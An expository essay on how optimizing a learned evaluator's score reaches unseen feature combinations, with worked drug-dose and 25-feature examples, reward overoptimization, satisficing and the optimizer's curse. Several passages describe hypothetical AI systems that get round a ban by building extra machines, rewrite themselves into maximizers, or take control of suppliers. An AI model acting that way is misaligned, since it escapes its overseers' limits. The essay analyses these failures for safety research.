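# How optimization reaches combinations of features that an evaluator was never trained on

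## Evaluators, training support and unseen combinations

Many computer systems choose among options by scoring them. A protein design laboratory cannot make and measure every candidate, so it fits a model to the candidates it has measured and uses the model to score the rest. A chatbot company collects people's ratings of some answers and fits a model that scores new ones. A Go program uses a model to estimate from a board position who is likely to win. Each of these models is an evaluator, a function learned from examples that gives every outcome a score.

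An evaluator contains anywhere from a handful to many billions of adjustable numbers. Training runs the evaluator on labeled examples and changes these numbers step by step until its scores are close to the labels, which might be measured binding strengths or people's ratings. This procedure does not directly check the score of any outcome that is not among the examples.

An optimizer is any process that searches for outcomes with a high score. It can be as simple as generating a hundred candidates and keeping the one that scores highest. The score is a proxy for true value, which is how good an outcome is by the standard the evaluator's builders had in mind, and people want the search to find outcomes with high true value. A strong optimizer tends to select outcomes that are extreme or combine features in unusual ways compared with the training examples, and for those outcomes the score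 can differ from the true value.

An outcome feature is a property of an outcome that may affect the outcome's value, such as the dose of a drug, the amino acid at one position in a protein, or the length of an answer. The training support is the set of outcomes that the process behind the training examples could have produced, including those that don't appear among the examples. For instance, a patient on 0.37 of a full dose is in the support if the process behind the records could have produced such a patient, even if the records contain none.

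### Three ways of leaving the support

Suppose a clinic has records of patients on drug A at doses up to 1 unit, patients on drug B at doses up to 1 unit, and no patients on both. A new patient might take 1.5 units of A alone, which is more than anyone in the records took. Another might take 1 unit of A with 1 unit of B, doses that appear in the records but never together. A third might take 1.5 units of A with 1 unit of B, which exceeds the recorded doses of A and also combines the two drugs.

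We can tell these cases apart by moving any out-of-range feature back to the nearest value that the training examples covered. The patient on 1.5 units of A alone then falls within the support, so the extreme dose was the only novelty. The patient on 1.5 units of A and 1 unit of B moves to full doses of both drugs, which is still outside the support. An outcome is an unseen combination if all its features are in range but it still lies outside the support.

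Let S be the training support and S_k the set of values that feature k takes in S. The product S_1 × S_2 × … × S_p contains every recombination of these values, and an unseen combination is a member of the product that is not in S. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*. They set aside cases where a single feature's test value falls in a gap within its training range or outside that range, since those are ordinary problems of interpolation and extrapolation.

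Ecologists made this distinction earlier because they fit models of where a species lives in one region and then apply them to another. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, built a tool that reports the two kinds of novelty separately and tried it on an Australian shrub. Every climate variable was within its reference range at 10,785 points worldwide, but 6,617 of those points had combinations of values absent from the reference data, which checking each variable separately would have missed.

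In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small image generators from scratch to draw simple shapes with a requested position, size, angle or count. These models make images rather than score them, but the same test categories apply to evaluators. After training on 75% of the possible pairings of position and angle, the models drew every unseen pairing correctly. When the requested angle was outside its training range, accuracy on angle fell to 0%, while accuracy on position stayed at 100%. When the position was outside its range, accuracy on position fell to 0.8%, and accuracy on angle fell to 54.4% even though the angles were familiar. When both were out of range, neither accuracy exceeded 2.2%.

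Unseen pairings of shape and count were harder. At the same 75% coverage, the models got the shape right only 10% of the time, and most of those images showed objects that touched and merged.

An evaluator usually receives an image, a text or a molecule rather than a list of features. *AnyGoal* (2026), a study of models that predict the consequences of actions, compares the joint support with the product of the single-factor supports to show that a case can be familiar in each factor and still produce an observation unlike any in training. A new combination of known properties may therefore give even the network's first layer an input unlike those it was trained on.

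### Why joint coverage is always thin

Twenty yes/no features of an outcome can combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. A set of 10,000 labeled examples is fairly large when each label requires an experiment or an expert's time, but it covers at most 0.95% of those combinations. Each additional yes/no feature halves that share.

The examples cover small groups of features much better. Twenty features form 190 pairs, each with four possible settings, and 1,140 triples, each with eight. If the 10,000 examples are random and balanced, each setting of a pair appears about 2,500 times and each setting of a triple about 1,250 times. Groups of fourteen cannot be fully covered, because fourteen features have 16,384 settings, more than there are examples. Whether thin coverage does harm therefore depends on how many features jointly determine the value. If only pairs matter, 10,000 balanced examples may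 be plenty.

Some experiments support this. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) found that small training sets gave poor results on new sequences of instructions, even when every instruction had appeared in training. A designed set of 16 tasks that contained every pair of instructions did much better. In tests on color and shape, Sethi and colleagues held the total number of images fixed and found that a wider variety of combinations raised accuracy on unseen ones, while more images of each combination brought no consistent gain.

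Real data are rarely balanced, however, because features correlate and people avoid some combinations on purpose. Prescriptions illustrate this well because the records are so large. Quinn and Shah (2017), in *A dataset quantifying polypharmacy in the United States*, analyzed 4.3 billion patient-months of insurance claims covering 864 drugs. They divided each patient's history into 30-day windows and listed the drugs taken in each. About 10% of the windows contained a set of drugs that occurred nowhere else in the database. The share was 20% in a random sample of 100,000 patients.

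Experiments cannot easily supply the missing combinations either. According to *Network-based prediction of drug combinations*, 1,000 approved drugs form 499,500 pairs, which would need testing against about 3,000 diseases and at several doses. That makes about 1.5 billion combinations of a drug pair and a disease, without varying the dose or adding a third drug.

### Interactions and the two-drug example

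Missing combinations would matter little if each feature contributed separately to value, because one could learn each contribution separately and add them up. An additive evaluator is one whose score is a sum of one term for each feature. An interaction is the part of an outcome's value that depends on features jointly and that no such sum can express.

A constructed example makes this concrete. Two drugs have doses a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the true value of a treatment is

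v(a, b) = a + b − 4ab.

The terms a and b are the two drugs' separate contributions, and −4ab is their interaction, which is zero whenever either dose is zero. The training patients took one drug or none, so the interaction was zero for all of them.

| Doses (a, b) | True value | In the training support? | Each dose within its range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | yes | yes |
| (1, 0) | 1 | yes | yes |
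| (0, 1) | 1 | yes | yes |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 0.25 | no | yes |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | no | yes |
| (1, 1) | −2 | no | yes |

Either drug alone at full dose has a value of 1, and both together have a value of −2. We can calculate the interaction from four values: v(1, 1) − v(1, 0) − v(0, 1) + v(0, 0) = −2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −4. For any additive function this quantity is zero, because each drug's contribution at each dose is added once and subtracted once.

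Under the formula, adding a full dose of B to a dose a of A changes the value by 1 − 4a, so adding B does harm once a exceeds one quarter. The change is a gain of 1 for a patient who takes no A and a loss of 3 when a is 1. The highest true value for any combination of doses is 1, which a patient can reach by taking a full dose of one drug alone. The training data already cover that treatment, so combining the drugs offers no further gain.

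The same split works for any number of features. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) write a prediction function as the sum of a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all features at once. (The split is unique only under further assumptions; in the drug example, measuring everything from a zero dose makes it unique.) With twenty yes/no features, the sum has one constant, 20 single-feature terms and 1,048,555 interaction terms. Most of the interaction terms may be zero or negligible in practice, but we can't tell which from data on single features.

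Training samples often have only one active variable each. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) studies this case, with test cases that have several active variables. Its examples are drug screens that test one compound at a time, experiments that silence one gene at a time, and tuning a model one setting at a time.

Some drugs are dangerous in combination. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2016), required prescription opioids and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, to carry its strongest warning about combined use, because both depress the central nervous system. It cited a North Carolina study with 7.0 overdose deaths per 10,000 person-years among patients on both and 0.7 among patients on opioids alone. This tenfold difference does not by itself establish an interaction, because the comparison lacks a rate for benzodiazepines alone and patients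 who receive both drugs may be sicker to begin with. In another study the agency cited, opioids contributed to 77% of the deaths in which benzodiazepines were a cause, which makes it less plausible that the two drugs' risks simply add.

A combination can be absent from the training data without involving an interaction between its features. If the true value had been a + b, the pair (1, 1) would still have been absent, but an additive evaluator would have scored it correctly. This kind of failure requires both a combination outside the training support and an evaluator that gets the joint effect wrong there, either because it misses a real interaction or because it has learned one that does not exist.

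### Why a range check passes the harmful combination

A natural safeguard is to record the range of each feature in the training data and distrust any outcome that falls outside it. In the two-drug example, the recorded doses of A and B each range from 0 to 1. The pair (1, 1) passes because the check tests each dose separately, and the records include patients who took a dose of 1 of each drug alone. Every other point in the square also passes, although the training patients' doses all lie on two of its edges. With twenty drugs and the same one-at-a-time design, the training data contain 21 of the 1,048,576 on/off combinations, but the range check accepts all 1,048,576.

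Chemists who predict the properties of molecules call this check the bounding box. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, note that it cannot detect empty regions inside the box and ignores correlations between features. Zurell, Elith and Schröder (2012), in *Predicting to new environments*, call the part of the box without data the "implied sample space", because a user who checks only the range of each feature implicitly treats that part as known.

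Checks that look at features jointly do better, but they still have limits. One option is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the training examples. For the two drugs, it is the triangle where a + b is at most 1. This excludes (1, 1) but includes (0.4, 0.4), where the separate contributions add up to 0.8 and the true value is 0.16. Zurell and colleagues instead divide each variable's range into bins, five by default, and flag any combination of bins that contains no training example. With reasonably fine bins, this would flag both points. Five bins for each of the six variables in their case study on black grouse in Switzerland give 15,625 combinations. Twenty variables would give about 95 trillion, so the check would flag nearly everything, including many outcomes that the evaluator scores accurately.

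### Beneficial interactions

Features can also be better together than their separate effects suggest. Zitnik, Agrawal and Leskovec (2018) write in *Modeling Polypharmacy Side Effects with Graph Convolutional Networks* that combining drugs may change their activity "favorably or unfavorably", and small clinical trials usually reveal neither kind of change. Thiazide diuretics, which lower blood pressure, can also lower potassium to an unhealthy level. *Prediction of Drug Combinations by Integrating Molecular and Pharmacological Data* notes that ACE inhibitors, another class of blood-pressure drugs, prevent this side effect when patients take the two together. An evaluator that added up single-drug effects would count the full loss of potassium against the combination.

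The drugs' separate effects determine whether an additive evaluator merely undervalues such a combination or misses it altogether. Suppose the true value is −0.5a − 0.5b + 3ab. Each drug alone at full dose is worth −0.5, and both together are worth 2. Adding up the single-drug results gives −1 for the pair, the lowest score of any treatment, so an optimizer that maximizes this evaluator's score will never propose the best treatment.

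## Why maximization selects extreme and unseen combinations

### Linear scores are highest at corners

An additive evaluator that fits the single-drug patients perfectly gives each treatment the score a + b. Among doses between 0 and 1, this score is highest at (1, 1), a corner of the square of possible doses, where the score is 2 but the true value is −2. Over any bounded region with flat sides, a linear score (a weighted sum of the features) reaches its maximum at a corner.

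Unless every weight is zero, a linear score rises at a constant rate in some direction, so moving that way from any point inside the region raises the score until we reach a side. The score is also linear along the side, so we can move along it without lowering the score until we reach an edge, and then along the edge to a corner. If two corners tie, every point on the line between them has the same score, but no point in the region scores higher than the best corner.

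If each feature has its own range, the region is a box. Its highest-scoring corner has every feature with a positive weight at the top of its range and every feature with a negative weight at the bottom. A feature with a weight of 0.001 goes to its limit just like one with a weight of 10. Training examples are rarely near this corner. If 20 features varied independently and evenly over their ranges, the chance that an example had all 20 in their best tenth would be 1 in 10^20.

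Features that share a limited total give a different kind of corner. Suppose the score is 3a + 2b + c, where a, b and c can't be negative and can add up to at most 1. The highest-scoring corner is a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, has the same geometry. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy, or rule for choosing actions, by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible frequencies form a region with flat sides, whose corners are policies that never choose at random. Expected reward is linear on this region. The researchers generated pairs of true and proxy rewards for small simulated environments and optimized the proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

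Their explanation is that inside the region, the steepest way to raise the proxy also raises the true reward, provided the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. When the path reaches a side of the region, it has to turn and follow that side, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Both rewards are linear here, so the true reward can fall without any interaction between the frequencies. It fell in a minority of experiments, so moving to a corner often does no harm.

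### Edge instantiation

In *Edge instantiation*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky hypothesizes that for most goals people might give an advanced AI system, whether written down or taught, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the space of solutions and looks like a weird extreme to the people who set the goal. If the goal is to produce as many smiling faces as possible, people picture happy humans, but the maximum consists of microscopic faces because smaller faces leave room for more of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the underlying point in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), writing that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values.

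Yudkowsky also expects simple patches to fail. A system told to fill a cauldron might flood the workplace, because its score keeps rising with the amount of water. If its builders forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it might build other machines to carry the water. The ban removes one extreme solution, but the best remaining solution is likely to be extreme in some other way.

The claim that maximization selects extreme values is a conjecture about most goals, but one version of it has been proved. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a world with several attributes that people value, where limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine optimizes a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. If the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could lower a missing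 attribute, use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, and get a higher score.

In an example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best outcome sets each attribute to 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that counts only the first two sets them to about 7.1 and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1. The loss is moderate because no attribute in this example can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can become arbitrarily large if the attributes missing from the proxy can fall far enough and the feasible states above any given level of value form a closed and bounded set.

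These losses come from attributes that the proxy leaves out. The value in the example is a sum, so a proxy that included all four attributes with the right weights would have been safe to maximize. An evaluator can also fail when it includes every feature with the right weight but leaves out how the features interact.

### Twenty-five ordinary features

At a corner, individual features are often extreme. But a combination can be very rare even when none of its features is extreme. In a constructed example, each outcome has 25 independent features, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The evaluator's score is their sum, S, which from here on replaces the earlier use of S for the training support. The variances of independent features add, so S has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5.

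The optimizer is best-of-n, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 1,000,000, we need the average of the largest of a million normal draws, which has no exact formula. A common approximation, √(2 ln n), gives 5.26 standard deviations, but it is only an upper bound (*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*). A closer formula, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4, gives 4.87 (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*). Numerical integration gives 4.86, so the winner's S is about 5 × 4.86 = 24.3. Only about one starting outcome in 1.7 million scores that high.

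All 25 features play the same role, so each contributes a twenty-fifth of the winner's total on average, or 0.97. This is an ordinary value, which about one starting outcome in six exceeds on any given feature. The winner is unusual because so many of its features are high together. On average, 21 of its 25 features are above zero, compared with 12 or 13 in a typical outcome.

A range check on each feature would usually miss this. In a training set of 10,000 outcomes from the same distribution, the highest value of each feature would be about 3.85, and only about 4% of winners have any feature above that. The chance that the training set includes even one example with an S as high as the winner's is about 0.6%, so the evaluator has almost certainly never been trained on anything like it. The winner is still within the support of the training distribution, because a normal distribution can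 produce any combination.

### The same shift from a KL penalty

A different optimizer produces the same pattern. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the distribution of selected outcomes has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over the selected outcomes, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which selection made each outcome more likely.

For best-of-n, the factor depends only on an outcome's rank. If a fraction u of starting outcomes score lower, best-of-n makes the outcome n·u^(n−1) times as likely. The logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and ln u averages −1/n over the winners, so the KL divergence is

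ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For a million draws this is 13.8 − 1.0 = 12.8 nats. The formula is exact here because no two outcomes have the same score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is only an upper bound when outcomes can repeat. With two equally likely outcomes, for instance, the true figure never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

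Developers of language models often maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting distribution, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Beirami and colleagues note that the best distribution for this objective comes from multiplying each outcome's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

If S is the score, exp(S/β) is a product of 25 factors, one for each feature, so the optimizer shifts each feature separately. A standard normal density is proportional to exp(−x²/2). Multiplying it by exp(x/β) gives a function proportional to exp(−(x − 1/β)²/2), which is the same bell curve moved up by 1/β. With β at about 1.03, each feature moves up by 0.97 and the average S is again 24.3.

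Moving a standard normal feature by δ takes δ²/2 nats. Shifting all 25 features by 0.97 takes 11.8 nats, whereas reaching the same S by moving a single feature by 24.3 would take 295, so the optimizer spreads the change across all the features. With more features, each would move less. A score 4.86 standard deviations above average requires a rise of 0.49 in each of 100 features, or 0.05 in each of 10,000.

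*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version. If an output consists of independent parts and its score is the sum of their scores, the optimal distribution adjusts each part separately, and the KL divergences add up. The paper also proves that best-of-n approaches this optimum as the number of parts grows. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to outputs in which each part depends on the one before it. For a single part, it finds that best-of-n matches the optimum exactly only if the scores follow a particular exponential distribution. Scores in the 25-feature example follow a normal distribution, and best-of-n needs a KL divergence of 12.8 nats to reach the same score that the penalized optimizer reaches with 11.8.

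### Adding a small interaction

So far nothing has gone wrong, because S could be exactly what people want. Now let the true value be

v = S − 0.1P,

where P is the sum of the products of all 300 pairs of features. Each pair interacts slightly, and two high values together are worth a little less than their sum.

This interaction is easy to overlook in the starting data. Each product has mean 0 and variance 1, and the products are uncorrelated with each other and with S. The interaction term therefore has variance 0.01 × 300 = 3, and v has variance 25 + 3 = 28. S explains 25/28 of this, or 89%. No additive evaluator predicts v better on the starting distribution, so more examples from it would not improve the additive fit.

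To find the true value of high-scoring outcomes, we need the average of P among outcomes with a given S. Squaring S gives the sum of the squared features plus twice P, so P is half the difference between S² and the sum of squares. Among outcomes with a given S, the sum of squares averages S²/25 + 24. The first part comes from the shared rise in all the features, and the second from the variation that remains around it. P then averages 0.48S² − 12, and the true value averages

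S − 0.048S² + 1.2.

At S = 24.3, this is 24.3 − 28.3 + 1.2 = −2.8, which is worse than the average starting outcome. The table gives averages over all winners for several values of n. For a million draws, the average is −2.9 rather than −2.8 because S varies between winners, and the squared term makes this variation lower the average.

| Candidates drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Average score S | Average rise per feature | Average true value |
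|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 33 | 2.5 | 10.4 | 0.42 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 19.3 | 0.77 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | 22.0 | 0.88 | −0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 24.3 | 0.97 | −2.9 |

The true value peaks at about 6 near best-of-33, although anything from best-of-20 to best-of-100 does about as well. By best-of-100,000 the entire gain is lost, even though the score is more than double what it was at the peak.

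The reversal happens because the interaction grows faster than the separate contributions. In a typical starting outcome, about half the 300 products are positive and half are negative, so they mostly cancel. Selection raises all the features together and makes most of the products positive. Doubling the rise in each feature doubles S but roughly quadruples P.

The example depends on all 300 interactions having the same sign. With random signs, they would explain as much of the variance in the starting data, but they would still largely cancel after selection. The winner's true value would then usually be within a few points of its score of 24.3. If every pair instead added 0.1 times its product, the winner would be worth about 51, twice its score. Missed interactions therefore do serious harm only if they are consistently negative in the direction the optimizer moves.

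Researchers call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that optimization "pushes you outside the range where the correlation exists". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls the failure strong if the goal falls toward its minimum as the proxy rises. The example meets this definition because −0.048S² eventually outweighs S, and the true value then falls without limit.

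For the penalized optimizer in the example, the average true value is d(7.07 − 2.4d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fitted a curve of the same form, d(α − βd) with constants α and β, to measured results. They used best-of-n to select language model answers with a learned evaluator, while a larger model supplied the true scores, and they confirmed the curve up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This resemblance doesn't show that interactions caused the decline in their experiment, because other kinds of error can produce a similar curve. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar change in score, so a safe number of nats for one optimizer may not be safe for another.

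### Scores that level off and hard limits

Many real scores do not keep rising as each feature increases, since a dose can be too high or an answer too long. If an evaluator has learned this, its maximum may lie well inside the range of every feature, and the argument about corners no longer applies.

Leveling off prevents extreme feature values, but the optimizer can still reach an unusual and harmful combination. Suppose each feature in the example contributes x − x²/2, which peaks at x = 1 and then declines. An additive evaluator with these terms scores highest, at 12.5, when all 25 features equal 1. A value of 1 is ordinary for any one feature, but fewer than one starting outcome in 10^15 has all 25 between 0.5 and 1.5. If the true value also includes the small interactions, they subtract 0.1 × 300 = 30 at this point, making the true value −17.5.

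Hard limits on individual features have a similar weakness. If an optimizer can choose each feature freely between −c and c, it will maximize the original score S by setting all 25 features to c, where the true value is 25c − 30c². This is positive only if c is below 0.83. A limit that tight would exclude nearly all the outcomes the evaluator learned from, because only about two in a million starting outcomes have all 25 features between −0.83 and 0.83.

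A limit on the combination works much better. If S is capped at 10.4, the true value of the selected outcomes stays near its peak. But choosing this number requires knowing roughly where the interactions begin to outweigh the gains, which the evaluator's score doesn't show. In the two-drug example, the convex hull, the triangle where a + b is at most 1, also limits the combination. The additive score is 1 everywhere along the triangle's sloping edge, so it ranks a full dose of one drug, which has a true value of 1, no higher than half doses of both, which have a true value of 0.

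### Weak search

The harm in the 25-feature example also requires a strong search. Best-of-n quickly becomes inefficient. Going from 100,000 draws to a million raises the winner's score by less than half a standard deviation. Raising every feature by 2 would require an S of 50, which is 10 standard deviations above average and would take about 10^23 draws.

Other optimizers don't have this limitation. Gradient ascent repeatedly changes an outcome in the direction that raises the score fastest, which here means raising all the features at the same rate. It can raise every feature to 2 in a few steps. About one starting outcome in 44 exceeds 2 on any given feature, but when every feature is at 2, the true value is 50 − 120 = −70.

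Weak search can also hide the problem. A developer who measured true value at best-of-1, best-of-10 and best-of-30 would get averages of about 0, 5.6 and 6.1, and might conclude that more search is always better. *Embedded Agency* warns that the proxy may show no sign of breaking down under weak optimization and then fail once optimization is strong enough. This makes extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than an error that grows steadily from the start.

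### Satisficing

Another response is to stop maximizing and use a satisficer, which accepts any outcome that is good enough. In the 25-feature example, it could draw candidates one at a time and keep the first with an S of at least 10.4. This would take about 54 draws on average, and the accepted outcome's true value would average about 6, as good as the peak for best-of-n. So satisficing works well here, provided the threshold is sensible and the candidates come from the starting distribution.

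Yudkowsky objects that a system with a good-enough goal may still maximize its probability of reaching that goal. Suppose the cauldron system gets a score of 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Adding water beyond four buckets doesn't raise the score, but the system may assign only a 99.9% probability to success. It could raise this to 99.99% by building more machines that keep refilling the cauldron in case one breaks.

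The same thing can happen in the 25-feature example. Suppose the finished product's S differs from the design's by a random error with a standard deviation of 5, and success means a finished S of at least 10.4. A design with an S of 10.4 succeeds half the time, and one with an S of 24.3 succeeds 99.7% of the time. Maximizing the probability of success therefore selects the design with the highest possible S, just as maximizing S does.

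A satisficer could avoid this by accepting any plan whose expected score, or probability of success, is high enough. Yudkowsky replies that this rule permits extreme plans as well as modest ones. If an earlier stage of the system ranks plans by some other measure and puts an extreme one first, the satisficer will accept it.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* adds an argument about systems that can rewrite themselves. A maximizer's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's, so becoming a maximizer can be an easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. A reader of the post gave this example. A satisficer whose threshold is an expected 9 paperclips faces a coin toss. If it loses, it gets 8, and if it wins, it can take 9 or wait for 10. After a win, it will take the 9, so its expected total before the toss is 8.5. A maximizer would wait for the 10, which raises the expected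 total to 9, so the satisficer can reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer.

Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Still, becoming a maximizer can be acceptable to a satisficer, and in cases like the game show it may be the only acceptable choice. When several plans are good enough, the satisficer's choice depends on the rule its designers gave it for choosing among them. The risk of rewriting also applies only to systems that can modify their own design, so a laboratory that takes the first protein above a threshold does not face it.

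Designers can also make the score fall again above the target. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that merely flattening the score above a certain level does not stop a system from trying to maximize it, and suggests a score that declines once the reward is satisfactory. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* finds a remaining problem when outcomes are uncertain. If a factory system's score is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets it makes, its expected score is

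−(variance of w) − (mean of w − 15)².

The system can bring the second term to zero by aiming for an average of 15 widgets. It can then raise its score only by reducing the variance, for example by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. The variance therefore becomes extremely small, even though the number of widgets stays ordinary.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) presents a system that plans without maximizing and without combining everything into one score. The user specifies a target set for several measures, and the system plans so that their expected totals fall inside the set. This removes the reward for minimizing variance, because only the expected totals have to meet the target. Many plans can meet it, and the system chooses among them by further criteria for performance and safety. Whether it avoids extreme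 combinations therefore depends on how well those criteria cover them.

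## Why the search finds the evaluator's errors

### The optimizer's curse

In the 25-feature example, the evaluator overlooked interactions that lowered the value of the winners. But selection can also go wrong when the evaluator's errors are random and average zero. A score is the sum of an outcome's true value and the evaluator's error, so choosing the highest score selects for overestimation as well as for value.

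Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect to get less than that estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. In their illustration, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average shortfall would be 2.04.

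The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value, because a much better option usually wins without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler explained in *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007) that a mistake in their original simulation made the effect seem to fade too quickly. If the three true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally reported, and the best option wins 73% of the time. If they are 3 apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 and the best option wins 98% of the time.

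The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse makes people expect too much but doesn't imply that they made a bad decision. He agrees with a reader that the winner's curse in auctions is similar, since the company that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs. The option with the highest estimate is still the best choice if all the estimates are equally reliable, but it may not be if some are less reliable than others.

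### Two pools of candidates

Suppose an optimizer can choose from two pools of 10,000 candidates each. In both pools, true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The familiar pool resembles the training examples, and the evaluator's errors there have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other pool consists of feature combinations that were not in the training examples, and the errors there have a standard deviation of 1. In both pools, the errors average zero and are independent of the true values.

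The variances of true value and error add, so scores have a variance of 1.01 in the familiar pool and 2 in the unseen pool. The largest of 10,000 standard normal draws averages 3.85, and multiplying this by each pool's standard deviation gives the average top score. The top candidate's expected true value is its score multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from true values, which is 99% in the familiar pool and 50% in the unseen pool.

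| Pool | Standard deviation of errors | Top score | True value of the top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Unseen | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The optimizer chooses the unseen candidate more than 99% of the time and loses 1.1 on average as a result. Neither pool is better, and the evaluator isn't biased toward either. Larger errors produce more extreme scores in both directions, and the optimizer selects only from the high ones.

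Searching more candidates increases the loss. With ten candidates in each pool, the top familiar one is worth 1.5 and the top unseen one 1.1, a difference of only 0.4. The unseen pool is still worth searching, because its top candidate is far better than a random one, which is worth 0 on average. A large enough unseen pool would also make up for the noisier scores. The top candidate from roughly 20 million unseen ones would match the best of 10,000 familiar ones. Since unseen combinations can outnumber familiar ones by much more than this factor of 2,000, the best outcome may well be among them.

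The example also assumes that each candidate's error is independent. If the evaluator overrated every unseen candidate by the same amount, it would rank them correctly, and the top one would be worth 3.85. Real errors probably fall between these two cases, because combinations that share features are likely to share some of the error.

If the unseen pool's errors are large enough, a higher score can mean a lower expected value. Suppose their standard deviation is 3 and we mix the two pools. A candidate that scores 1.7 is then worth 0.87 on average, while one that scores 3 is worth only 0.44, because a score of 3 almost certainly belongs to an unseen candidate. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* points to a related result by Denrell and Liu (2012), in which picking the option that looks best predictably picks the wrong one if reliability varies enough. Their model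 concerns success in general. According to *A normative theory of luck*, it predicts that the most successful people tend to owe their results to settings where early luck reinforces itself, so exceptional success can be a sign of lower merit.

### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward what one would have guessed before making it. If that prior guess is m, the corrected estimate is

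w × score + (1 − w) × m, where w = 1/(1 + (σ_error/σ_value)²).

Here σ_error is the standard deviation of the errors and σ_value is the standard deviation of the true values. In the two-pool example, m is 0, and w is 0.99 for the familiar pool and 0.5 for the unseen one. The top score becomes 3.8 in the familiar pool and 2.7 in the unseen one, so the optimizer now picks the familiar candidate.

The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, tested the correction on simulated charity programs, 15 with good evidence and 15 speculative. True effects had the same spread in both groups, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative programs. Over ten thousand runs, a speculative program had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing the highest estimate was wrong about 70% of the time. Always choosing the top well-evidenced program saved nearly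 twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall. Choosing by the corrected estimates led to a well-evidenced program 90% of the time and was right 75% of the time.

These simulations used the true spreads, which people rarely know. Partly for this reason, the charity evaluator GiveWell does not apply the formula, but titotal reports that it makes its own adjustments. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment.

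Unseen combinations make the problem worse. A developer who measured the evaluator's errors only on familiar candidates would find a standard deviation of 0.1 and might assume the same for the unseen pool. The correction would then multiply every score by 0.99 and leave the unseen candidate on top. A rough estimate would be enough to change this result, since the familiar candidate comes out ahead if the developer assumes any standard deviation above about 0.65 for the unseen pool. But even a rough estimate requires measurements from that pool or an assumption about how errors grow outside the training support.

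### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its relationship with the goal, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They note that several often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Selecting states whose proxy value exceeds a threshold therefore favors both high goal values and high noise, so the selected states are better than average but not as good as the proxy suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure.

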